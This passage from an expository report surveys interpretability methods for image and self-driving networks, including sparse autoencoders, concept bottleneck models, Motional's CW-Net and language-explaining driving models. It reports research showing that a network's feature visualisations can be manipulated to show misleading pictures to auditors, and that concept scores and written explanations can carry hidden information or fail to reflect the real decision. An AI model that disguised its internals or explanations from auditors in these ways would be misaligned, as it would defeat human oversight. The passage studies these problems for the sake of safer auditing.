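The optimised picture does excite the unit, but it may not show how the unit responds to ordinary photographs. Suppose two units both reach their maximum activation of 1 on the same ideal picture of a car and their minimum of 0 on the same grey square. Their visualisations are identical, even if one has an activation of 0.9 for most real cars and the other has 0.1. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves that this problem is general. Without strong extra knowledge about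 the network, a visualisation is not guaranteed to show even whether a new picture's activation is closer to the unit's maximum or its minimum.

They also tested an ordinary InceptionV1 network. In the first two thirds of its layers, the visualisation for a class and photographs of that class activated units about as differently as photographs of two different classes did. The activations became more similar only in the later layers. A picture that strongly activates the final "car" unit may therefore do so by a different path through the network than photographs of cars do.

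A company could even fake its network's feature visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues built a circuit of six units, one of which distinguishes photographs from the optimised pictures used in visualisation. With it, they could make a unit respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed something else, such as a doughnut. When they manipulated every visualisation in the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming a theory about it, and they warn regulators not to rely on it when auditing someone else's model.

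### Testing a concept by its direction

An engineer who already has a concept in mind can use concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. To test whether wheels matter to a network's "car" score, she collects pictures of wheels and random pictures, records the activations each picture produces in one layer, and fits a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is the direction in which activations become most wheel-like, according to this classifier.

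For each picture of a car, she then calculates the slope of the "car" score along v. The result of the test is

(number of car pictures with a positive slope) / (number of car pictures).

If the slope is positive for 170 of 200 cars, the result is 0.85. She would compare this with results for directions made from random pictures, since some of those results will also be high by chance. The test counts a slope of 0.001 the same as a slope of 10, so a high result doesn't mean wheels have a large effect. If all her pictures of wheels include tarmac, v may partly represent the road.

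Saini and Papalexakis point out that this method relies on concepts people have chosen beforehand. Network dissection has the same limitation. The method is still useful to someone who suspects a particular shortcut. The group that rejected Adebayo and colleagues' faulty dog classifier had used this kind of test.

### Why one unit responds to cats and cars

Many units don't match any single concept. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its visualisation contains whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, so it isn't detecting something that cats and cars share. Researchers call such units polysemantic. These units make circuits hard to read because if two connected units have five meanings each, the weight between them could stand for 25 different connections.

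Olah and colleagues trace the problem to what they call superposition. In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs, instead of keeping a separate unit for cars. This lets the network store more features than it has units, and it causes little confusion as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

A network with only two units, A and B, could store three features this way:

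| Picture | Activation of A | Activation of B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Unit A seems to respond to both cats and cars, and the second unit to both dogs and cars, so neither can identify a car alone. If both units are active, the picture contains a car, unless it contains both a cat and a dog.

### Bigger networks are no easier to read

If a shortage of units causes superposition, larger networks might be easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million learned numbers. Some had trained on about a million pictures, others on 400 million. The study covered 767 units and had more than 1,900 participants. Participants saw nine pictures that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then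 chose which of two new photographs activated it more.

When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the smallest, and the two most modern designs did slightly worse. Optimised pictures helped less than photographs did for every network.

Even 80% overstates how interpretable the networks are, because the new photographs were the most extreme ones in ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs for two of the networks, people's accuracy dropped sharply, and it was close to chance when the examples were optimised pictures. People may recognise the car that activates a unit most without knowing much about how the unit responds to an ordinary car.

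The study leaves open whether much larger networks are different, because the owners of the biggest vision model at the time, which had 22 billion parameters, hadn't released it. It also covers only single units. In the example above, nobody could find the car feature by studying A or B separately, but someone might find it by studying them together.

### Separating features with a sparse autoencoder

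A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that does this. It learns to describe the activations in one layer of the original network as a combination of features, usually more features than the layer has units, with only a few active at a time. An encoder turns the activations x into feature values z, and a decoder turns those back into an estimate x̂ of the activations:

z = max(0, W₁x + b)

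x̂ = W₂z.

Here W₁, W₂ and b are learned numbers. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature values).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on active features. For units A and B, the encoder could be

cat = max(0, A − B)

dog = max(0, B − A)

car = max(0, 2.5A + 2.5B − 2.5),

and the decoder A = cat + 0.7 × car and B = dog + 0.7 × car. A photograph of a car, with both units at 0.7, gives a car feature of 1 and nothing for the other two, and the decoder recovers both activations exactly. The combination "0.7 cat and 0.7 dog" would recover them too. But if λ is 0.1, its penalty is 0.14 and the car's is 0.10, so training favours the car.

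That preference can also produce a wrong answer. If a photograph contains a cat and a dog, both units are at 1, and this encoder outputs a car feature of 2.5 and no cat or dog feature.

Many recent autoencoders replace the penalty with a fixed limit, keeping only the k largest feature values. The features in either version are unnamed, so a person usually names each one by looking at the pictures that activate it most.

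### Changing a feature to see what happens

If a feature in a driving network represents a stop sign, raising its value should make the car brake. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues tested predictions like this in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026). Their network uses a front camera, the car's recent movement and a route instruction (left, right or straight) to propose 50 paths, then picks one. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations it uses to make this choice.

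Grouping features that tended to be active together produced groups that matched the route instruction in 98.3% of scenes. This match is less impressive because the instruction is one of the network's inputs. The camera image accounted for only 14.3% of the variation in the features by itself and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs.

The researchers then edited the camera images, turning green lights red or adding stop signs or pedestrians, and recorded which features changed. Separately, they raised each of the most responsive features by hand and measured the effect on braking. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one explains about 3% of the variation in the other. The abstract calls the effects of changing features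 "predictable", which seems generous for braking. The paper's list of limitations is more cautious, and notes that the tests used recorded scenes, so the car's choices didn't affect what happened next.

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) used sparse autoencoders on two other driving networks. In one of them, which rates each possible path on several criteria, they found a group of features for a car ahead. These features influenced the collision ratings much more strongly for paths likely to hit that car, as one would hope. But one of the features also influenced the rating for obeying traffic lights. A car close in front often means there is a junction or a red light, so the network had learned to use the car as a clue. An engineer could now test this possible shortcut with scenes in which the car ahead runs a red light.

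Motzkus and Bernhard also switched off three features that seemed to harm several ratings. The network's overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593. It left the drivable area less often and caused fewer collisions, but its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so part of the change was more cautious driving. They chose the features by their influence on the ratings rather than by what they represented. The experiment is therefore evidence that changing a network's features can improve it, but not that the improvement depended on understanding them.

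The comparison with the original network is also shaky, because adding another autoencoder raised that network's score from 0.524 to 0.552 with no features switched off. Switching off random sets of three features would be a useful control.

Results outside driving are mixed too. Gagvani and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues could steer the movements of object-handling robots by changing single features. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to CLIP's image encoder. Amplifying selected features improved CLIP's results by up to 21% in a test designed to show the best possible case. But the features that mattered most for reconstructing the activations didn't necessarily help with the task. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations, so it may devote little capacity to a feature that matters a lot for driving.

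### How much of a network anyone has explained

Autoencoders look best when judged by reconstruction. The main autoencoder in Motzkus and Bernhard's study reproduced 99.5% of the variation in its layer, but inserting it into the network lowered the driving score from 0.524 to 0.496. Even a perfect reconstruction would leave the features unnamed, and Motzkus and Bernhard say that naming all of them is generally not feasible.

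Bau and colleagues explained about half the units in one layer of AlexNet, but only in the weak sense of giving each a rough name. That count covers units that people could describe and that the software labelled acceptably. Olah and colleagues explained some circuits far more thoroughly, but wrote that they had "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that just measuring how well people understand each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. A carmaker could easily afford that, but it would have to repeat the work after retraining the network, and it couldn't use a low score to work out what the units do.

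### Showing that a cyclist feature is missing

If a self-driving car hits a cyclist and the list of named features from its network doesn't include one for cyclists, an investigator can't conclude that the network was unable to detect them. The network may detect cyclists by combining a feature for bicycle wheels with one for people, or it may spread the cyclist feature over many units. The person who named the features may also have missed the one for cyclists.

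The autoencoder may also lack the feature because cyclists were rare in its training data. If they appear in one image in 10,000, and omitting the feature adds 0.5 to the squared error for each of those images, the average error rises by only 0.00005, so training only weakly favors learning the feature. Gagvani and colleagues also excluded very rarely active features when they grouped the rest.

The investigator would learn more by adding cyclists to 300 recorded scenes in which the car should slow down. If the network responded to cyclists in at least 1% of such scenes, the chance of seeing no response in any of the 300 would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She could run this test without naming any features, but unnatural edits could distort the result.

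Finding a cyclist feature wouldn't settle the matter either, because the chosen path might not depend on it. In one scene that Motzkus and Bernhard examined, the most active features weren't the ones that most influenced the path. The investigator would have to switch the feature off and check whether the path changed.

### Features as evidence in court

These methods could matter to a defendant whom face matching has picked out. An expert with access to the network might find a feature that responds to shadows, switch it off and compare the two faces again. If the similarity score fell from 0.93 to 0.6, that would suggest the match depended on a shadow. But the prosecution could reply that the feature also responds to deep-set eyes, and the expert would need to rule that out. Brightening the photograph and running the search again would be easier for a jury to follow, though the expert might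 not have thought of it without first finding the feature.

A court should be more sceptical if the only evidence is a feature's name. In Gagvani and colleagues' tests, an expert who used a feature's response to stop signs, red lights and pedestrians to predict its effect on braking would have been wrong about four times in ten. If the company that built the network also supplied the pictures, Geirhos and colleagues' doughnut is a good reason to ask for independent tests on real photographs.

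## Models that must decide through named concepts

Naming a network's features after training is slow, and the names are often unreliable. Some developers therefore choose readable parts before training and design the network so that its output depends on them. These parts may be named concepts, such as "red light", or pieces of example photographs.

### Matching a bird's crest to a stored photograph

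A prototype network classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet. Rudin helped to build it, so it is a good test of her claim that interpretability doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

ProtoPNet begins with an ordinary CNN, which turns a 224×224 picture into a 7×7 grid, as *Human-aligned Deep Learning* describes. Each of the 49 cells contains a list of numbers, and each prototype is another list of the same length. The network calculates the squared distance between a prototype and every cell, takes the smallest, d², and converts it into a similarity:

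similarity = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)).

The constant ε keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. A squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a squared distance of 1 gives about 0.7. The last layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each class. Suppose a bird's crest matches one cardinal prototype with a similarity of 2.4, its wing matches another with 0.7, and both weights are 1. The "cardinal" score is then 3.1. The network can display the two training photographs and show that the crest contributed 2.4 points.

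*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, describes three training steps. First, gradient descent adjusts the CNN and the prototypes while the last layer stays fixed. The loss has two extra terms at this stage, according to *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. One encourages some part of each picture to be close to a prototype, and the other keeps pictures away from the prototypes of other classes. Second, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training picture, so that people can look at it. Third, it adjusts the weights in the last layer. The method needs only the name of the bird in each picture, so nobody has to label crests or wings.

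Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet is about as accurate as the same kind of network without prototypes, and that several ProtoPNets together can match some of the best deep models. But a person can follow the calculation only after the CNN has done most of it. They can check that 2.4 + 0.7 = 3.1, but not why the crest scored 2.4. The reason might be its red colour, its pointed shape or the texture of its feathers. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) tries to explain such scores by measuring how much properties such as colour and shape affect each match.

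The location of a match can also be misleading. A cell in the 7×7 grid corresponds to a square of 32×32 pixels in the image, but in a deep CNN its numbers usually depend on a much larger area. The display might outline the crest even though the match depended partly on the branch below.

### A layer of named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used words instead of example pictures. Their network has a **concept layer**, in which training makes each unit stand for a named concept, and the decision has to pass through it. If x is the image, the network calculates

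ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ),

where ĉ is the list of concept scores and ŷ is the decision. The first part, g, is a deep network. The second, f, can be as simple as a weighted sum.

For a car, f might be

braking score = 4 × pedestrian in path + 3 × red light − 2,

with the car braking if the result is above zero. If a shadow produces a pedestrian score of 0.9 and there is no red light, the braking score is 3.6 − 2 = 1.6, so the car brakes. An engineer who replays the scene can set the pedestrian score to 0. The braking score becomes −2, and she knows that the false pedestrian caused the stop. This kind of correction, which Koh and colleagues call an intervention, works because the image has no other route to the decision.

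Koh and colleagues imagined a radiologist correcting the model's concepts while reading an X-ray. A driver at 40 miles per hour has no time to make such corrections, so in cars the method is more useful to engineers and investigators than to drivers.

The network needs training images with concept labels as well as answers, and there are three ways to use them:

- independent training, in which g learns to predict the concepts and f learns the answer from the true concepts;
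- sequential training, in which g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions;
- joint training, in which both learn together by minimising L_Y + λ × (sum of the concept losses), where L_Y is the loss for the answer.

A large λ makes joint training resemble sequential training. If λ is close to zero, the concept labels hardly matter and the result is an ordinary network.

The researchers tried all three on two tasks. In one, the network graded arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. In the other, it identified 200 species of bird in 11,788 photographs using 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. The X-ray column gives the typical error in the grade, which has four levels.

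| Model | Error, X-ray grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent concept model | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential concept model | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint concept model | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Network with concepts as a side output | 0.425 | 16.2% |

Koh and colleagues call the concept models competitive with the standard network. The network in the last row is a fairer comparison, because it also learned from the concept labels but didn't have to base its decisions on the concepts. The joint model did about as well as that network on X-rays, but its error rate on birds was 3.7 percentage points higher. The independent and sequential models had error rates on birds about 8 points higher than that network's.

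Radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the arthritis grade, so a network that predicts them correctly has most of the information it needs to predict the grade. The bird concepts don't identify the species nearly as well. Joint training lets the network adjust its concept scores to improve its final prediction, which may explain why it did better than the other two methods on birds. But an adjusted score may no longer measure the concept it is named after.

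### Extra information in a concept score

Suppose there are four equally common species of bird, two with curved beaks and two with straight ones. Knowing whether a bird's beak is curved halves the number of candidates, so it provides one bit of information about the species. A network might give the two curved-beaked species "curved beak" scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and the other two 0.2 and 0.1. Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept accuracy is 100%. But each species has a different score, so the score also identifies the exact species, which takes two bits.

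Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the answer as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the network's score for it, Y is the answer, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In the example, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1.

Leakage undermines corrections. Suppose a birdwatcher sees a curved beak and raises the model's score for it from 0.8 to 1, just to confirm that the beak is curved. The last layer has learned to treat higher scores as evidence for the first species, so her correction may change a right answer to a wrong one.

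Some designs use a simple remedy: they round each score to 0 or 1 before the last layer. In the example, this removes the extra bit. Other designs instead represent each concept with a list of numbers, called a concept embedding, to recover lost accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that these embeddings may leak even more than single scores.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) supports that warning, though with only one training run for each design. It measures leakage, the average amount by which a predicted concept reveals more about the answer than the true concept does. Leakage was 0.098 for concept embeddings and 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck. It was only 0.002 for a third design, which rates how well concepts and answers fit together, but that design predicts the answer from the image without needing its concepts. A buyer who compared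 only leakage would therefore choose a model whose concepts explain very little.

### Why bird concepts can be too accurate

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the accuracy on the bird photographs comes from the concepts. The researchers trained classifiers to name the species using only the concept labels that people had given to individual photographs. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept models exceed 70%. The researchers don't regard 37.5% as a strict limit, because only one online worker labelled each photograph and an image may contain evidence that a yes-or-no label misses, but the gap is still large enough to need an explanation.

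One source of the gap is the way Koh and colleagues prepared the labels. To reduce errors, they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. A photograph that shows only a bird's head therefore gets a label for leg colour too. Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-wide labels matched the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, so a network that reported only what it could detect in each photograph should score about 82% on the species-wide labels. Koh and colleagues' networks scored about 97%, probably by recognising the species first and then reporting the concepts that usually go with it, although the design is meant to work in the opposite order.

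Rounding can't fix this, because 112 yes-or-no answers together can identify a species even if no single answer contains extra information. Rounding didn't always work with labels for individual photographs either. When Saralajew and colleagues trained an ordinary concept bottleneck on such labels, a simple classifier could still recover the species from the rounded concepts 52% of the time.

A model with concept embeddings relied heavily on information outside the concept scores it displayed. When trained on the individual labels, it identified 67.5% of birds, but a simple classifier that used only its concept scores identified 52.2%. Someone reading the scores therefore couldn't reconstruct many of the model's decisions.

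The researchers then limited how much of the image each concept score could depend on. With an ordinary network, which can combine evidence from the whole bird, a simple classifier recovered the species from the concept scores 72% of the time. This fell to 43% when each feature depended on a patch of 33×33 pixels, 32% for 17×17 and 16% for 9×9. Concept accuracy also fell, from 96% to 90%, 84% and 76%, because a small patch may not contain a whole shape or pattern. Changing the network can have other effects, so the drop from 72% to 43% isn't an exact measure of leakage.

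Small patches also let researchers trace each concept score to a place in the picture. With species-wide labels, the scores for wing, body and tail concepts often came from the head, which is a good guide to the species. The strongest response was near the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With labels for individual photographs, these figures were more balanced, at 59% and 46%, but the figures for tail and leg concepts were still below 10%.

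Finally, the researchers blurred the part of the bird that each concept describes. In the embedding model, this lowered the concept score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, twice as much as blurring a random area did. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. If someone hid a bird's red wing, the model might name a different species and still report a red wing.

Saralajew and colleagues mention Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. The argument is reasonable if the aim is to identify as many birds correctly as possible, but it doesn't help a crash investigator who wants to know whether a score for "stopped vehicle" came from a stopped vehicle.

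### From photographs to driving

Developers of driving systems need concept labels for many rare situations. Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction*, built a concept bottleneck that predicts a human driver's next manoeuvre from a video of the road and another that records where the driver is looking. The model bases its prediction on 17 named explanations, such as "road is clear ahead on the left lane". The team labelled 1,568 clips by hand, with ten people helping to settle ambiguous cases, but the explanation that the car is nearing an intersection with a green light appeared only 15 times. They kept a tenth of the clips for testing, so the test set would have one or two examples of this explanation, too few to establish whether the network had learned it.

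Engineers at Motional, a robotaxi company, and researchers at MIT built the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which adds a concept layer to a planner that already works. The preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) described it, and Nature published the research in September 2026. The team trained CW-Net on 130 million examples with concept labels, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

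Motional's original planner generates possible paths, gives each one a reward score and picks the best. Kenny and colleagues left most of the planner's learned numbers unchanged and inserted a concept classifier, g, which turns the planner's internal numbers, h, into scores, ĉ, for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A new reward layer, f, uses these scores to rate the paths.

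CW-Net's new parts were trained to copy the original planner's choices as well as to predict the concepts. If the original planner would stop and the new reward layer would continue, training adjusts the new parts so that the two agree more often. CW-Net is therefore supposed to make the same decisions as the original planner, including the bad ones, and to give the reasons for them.

The concept-based model seems to copy the planner well. In Tomov (2026), *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, one of the engineers puts the difference in driving performance between the two at less than 1%. He adds that the planner was an earlier, experimental version with "notable gaps", which made it a good subject for explanations.

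### Parked cars, a cone and a cyclist

Kenny and colleagues tested the system in a Motional car on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel. In the first of three tests, which involved parked cars, they used a variant that ran the concept classifier alongside the original planner, so the decision didn't pass through the concepts. The explanations were therefore post-hoc, and the test can't support the claim that CW-Net's explanations are faithful by design.

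In the second test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped. CW-Net's display indicated a stopped vehicle ahead, although there wasn't one. This gave the engineers something specific to investigate, whereas removing the cone had only ruled out one cause. Tomov attributes the phantom vehicle to the planner's training data.

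In the third test, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, so the driver thought the planner was handling the cyclist well. But the score for "close to cyclist" was low, and the driver became more careful. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the team later found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had set up this experimental planner to use information about cyclists. The planner chose paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a backup braking system stopped the car.

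This is probably the best evidence in the project that interpretability can improve safety. Anyone who judged the planner only by what the car did would have found no fault with it, and might have trusted it in a situation where the backup system couldn't stop in time. But the display alone couldn't identify the cause, so the engineers had to examine the system. A low cyclist score could also have meant that the concept classifier was poor at recognising cyclists, in which case the planner might have been working properly.

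The researchers left out a fourth situation because its cause turned out to be in the part of the planner that generates possible paths. The concept layer only affects how the planner rates those paths. If the planner never generates a good path, the concepts can't explain why the car didn't take it.

### Predicting what the car will do

A few track tests can't establish how much the explanations help people in general. The 2024 preprint included an online study with 120 participants. According to The Rundown, the published research includes one study with nine Motional experts and 30 nonexperts, and another that analysed 99 people after excluding those who failed attention checks. The 99-person study compared CW-Net's concepts with information about speed and steering, which is sensible because any extra display might make people pay more attention.

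Participants given the concept explanations were better at predicting the car's behaviour, including during surprising events. MIT News calls the improvement significant but doesn't give its size, so it is unclear whether a safety driver would notice the benefit. The scenes in the study of 99 people were recorded by Motional on real roads in Las Vegas while a person drove the car, so the planner's decisions never affected what happened on the road.

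The participants also had no car to control. The Rundown reports that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display, and that the researchers want any commercial version to avoid distracting people. Displaying concept scores could usefully warn an attentive driver, but it could also give an inattentive one, like Uber's operator in Tempe, another reason to look away from the road.

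### What CW-Net's explanations are faithful to

In the main version of CW-Net, the concept scores determine by construction how the planner rates paths. This is an advantage over a heat map, which may have no connection to the decision. Tomov makes a stronger claim about CW-Net, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". The cyclist test is a counterexample, since the backup system braked without using the concepts.

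But a score can cause a decision without measuring what its label says. The 2024 preprint reports a precision of 23% for the concepts and an F1 score of 0.31. Precision is the share of reported concepts that are really present. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of present concepts that the classifier reports:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For example, suppose a stopped vehicle is ahead in 100 of 10,000 scenes. The classifier reports it in 48 of these and also in 159 scenes where there isn't one. Its precision is 48/207, or 23%, its recall is 48%, and its F1 is 0.31. It is right about 97.9% of all scenes because it correctly reports nothing in most of them, but the display's "approaching stopped vehicle" message is wrong about three times out of four.

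Some of these mistakes may be informative. If the planner reacts as though a vehicle were ahead, as it apparently did in the cone test, a score that wrongly indicates a vehicle can still accurately reflect the planner's reaction. Checking the scores against the labels can't separate this case from an error introduced by the classifier. If training to copy the planner also adjusts the concept classifier, it could push the scores towards whatever predicts the planner's choice, as joint training did with the birds. When Saralajew and colleagues added joint training to their most restricted model, the scores contained more information about the species, but concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

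An engineer could test a concept in the same two ways as a feature, by adding a stopped vehicle to a recording and by setting the concept's score to zero. CW-Net's design makes the second test easy, but the first is still needed.

CW-Net's explanations also may not describe the original planner. Its reward layer replaces the original one and learns to make the same choices, but two planners can make the same choice for different reasons. The original might slow down because of a junction, while CW-Net slows down because of "approaching stopped vehicle". If Motional drives with CW-Net in control, the explanations apply to the planner in the car. If it uses CW-Net only to study the original, the explanations are post-hoc again, and engineers need to confirm them by experiment.

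The planner in the preprint receives a list of objects that the perception system has already detected, so CW-Net doesn't explain why the system detected them. If the perception network mistook a shadow for a parked van, CW-Net might correctly report "approaching stopped vehicle" as the planner's reason to brake. The engineer would learn that the planner responded sensibly to a false object, but would still have to find out why the deep vision model detected a van.

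### Does accuracy have to suffer?

For images, Rudin claims only that some forms of interpretability don't reduce accuracy. ProtoPNet and the joint concept model support this claim to some extent, but both leave most of the calculation to an ordinary deep network. The results for birds suggest that a concept model keeps its accuracy partly by using information that its concepts aren't supposed to contain.

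The more encouraging X-ray results suggest that a concept layer loses little accuracy when experts already have a short list of concepts that nearly determines the answer, and when people have labelled those concepts in each image. Some driving decisions may be like this, since "red light" and "pedestrian in path" justify braking in most scenes where they apply. But a strict concept layer would discard subtler cues, such as a pedestrian's glance over her shoulder, unless somebody included them as concepts.

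CW-Net's planner starts from detected objects, so its difference of less than 1% may not hold for planners that start from images. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, worked with camera images and report that interpretability improved driving. They trained a network's features to respond to different parts of the image rather than all to the same parts. In a driving simulator, their system used only one camera, yet it had fewer infractions and completed more of its routes than leading competitors. However, their method shows where a feature responds without naming it.

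Face matching is probably the hardest case. Police arrested Robert Dillon after a false match. A matcher that had to decide through concepts such as "scar on forehead" would have given him something specific to dispute. Suppose it used 20 yes-or-no features, each of which applied to half the population independently of the others. These would allow about 1.05 million (2²⁰) combinations, so about 37 images in a gallery of 38.5 million would share any given combination. If the software read each feature correctly 95% of the time, it would get all 20 right for only 36% of photographs. The designers could add more features, but people have few words for the small differences between similar faces. They could also let the scores carry extra information, which would make the matches more accurate but the concept names less reliable as descriptions of what the scores measure.

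## Driving models that explain themselves in words

A language model, unlike a concept layer, can describe almost anything in a sentence. Several recent driving systems therefore combine a vision model with a language model and output both a path and a reason for it, such as "slowing for the cyclist".

The language model takes in the numbers that the vision model computes from the camera images, along with the car's recent movement and route. It writes the sentence one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word, given the images and the words so far. The path is a list of positions for the next few seconds. Researchers call a model that connects images and text a vision-language model, and one that also produces a path a vision-language-action model.

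### Where the sentence comes in

If x is the input (images, recent movement and route), c the sentence and a the path, there are three designs:

- words after the path: the system chooses a from x, then writes c from a and x;
- words beside the path: the system chooses a from x and writes c from x, but a doesn't depend on c;
- path conditioned on the words: the system writes c from x, then chooses a from both c and x.

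A sentence that the system writes after choosing the path is a post-hoc explanation. It can't have influenced the choice, but it may still be accurate. *VLAD* (Gariboldi, Tokida and colleagues, 2025) mentions Hint-AD, which gives the language model the driving network's intermediate results, so the sentence can draw on what the planner computed. But a language model given a cyclist and a braking path could also name the cyclist as the reason for braking just because that is plausible.

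XYZ-Drive, built by Patapati and colleagues, reads steering and speed from one part of the network's output and starts its explanation from another, in a single run. They claim that this eliminates mismatches between action and reason, but they don't test it. For example, the steering could depend on the lane markings while the explanation depends on a cyclist.

When the path is conditioned on the words, the sentence can affect the driving but isn't guaranteed to, because the images also affect the path directly. Suppose the planned braking is 0.95 × (danger in the image) + 0.05 × (danger in the sentence), with both dangers on a scale from 0 to 1. If both start at 1 and someone rewrites the sentence so that its danger drops to 0, the braking falls only from 1 to 0.95. With a strict concept layer, the images can't bypass the concepts in this way.

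### VLAD and Alpamayo

VLAD adds a language model to an existing end-to-end driving network called VAD. The language model outputs a command, such as "turn left", and a sentence that justifies it. It passes only the command to VAD, which plans the path without using the justification.

Gariboldi and colleagues tested VLAD on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each. The collision rate of the planned paths was 0.15%, compared with 0.22% for VAD alone. The average distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.72 to 0.94 metres, which the researchers attribute to more cautious driving. These results are evidence for the commands, but they don't test the sentences.

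The researchers evaluated VLAD's explanations by comparing them with reference explanations from a larger language model, which had also written the training examples. Training raised the score for matching word sequences from 20 to 65 out of 100. VLAD could get a perfect score by copying the larger model's wording, even if the explanations didn't give the real causes of its commands. VLAD takes about 0.8 seconds to produce a short explanation, during which a car at 40 miles per hour travels 14 metres.

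NVIDIA's Alpamayo models first write a one-sentence explanation, such as "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead in the same lane". A second network then produces the path from the language model's internal state, so the path is conditioned on the explanation. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) credits contributors with building labelling tools and an automatic labelling system for these explanations. The model therefore learns from labelled examples what a plausible reason looks like, which is different from learning to report its own computation.

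Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, tested Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded clips. Its paths were on average 2.00 metres from the human driver's, compared with 6.32 metres for a rule that assumes the car continues straight at constant speed. Both researchers work for NVIDIA.

### Answers without pictures

A model that bases its answers on what its cameras show should do badly when they are off. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with a benchmark called DriveBench, which has 20,498 questions about driving scenes. They tested 12 vision-language models in 17 settings: clean images, images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog, water on the lens or a failed camera, and completely black images.

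Another language model marked the answers for correctness and for the quality of the explanation. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, scored 75.8 on planning questions with clean images and 73.2 with black ones. Part of this could be generous marking, so the researchers also counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions. On questions about what other road users were doing, with three options each, the results varied widely:

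| Model | Correct with images | Correct without images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% |

The larger Qwen model and Phi-3 evidently used the pictures for these questions. GPT-4o did just as well without the pictures, perhaps because each question gave the camera and the object's position in the image, which are clues to how the object is moving. People answered 93.3% of the questions correctly with clean images.

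When the questions mentioned that the images were damaged, many models' accuracy fell, partly because they began to answer that the image was too poor to judge. Some models could therefore recognise a bad image but rarely mentioned it unless prompted. Most of the models in DriveBench are general-purpose ones from 2024, and they were answering questions rather than choosing paths. The results are a reason to be wary of plausible answers in general, but they don't establish how a newer driving model behaves.

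### When the sentence changes in fog

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested the driving model Alpamayo-R1 under poor conditions. They altered each clip in eight ways, adding fog, noise, darkness or glare, and compared the model's sentence and path with those for the clean clip. The sentence changed in 5,443 of 15,968 comparisons. The path deviated by 21.8 metres on average when the sentence changed and by 4.1 metres when it didn't.

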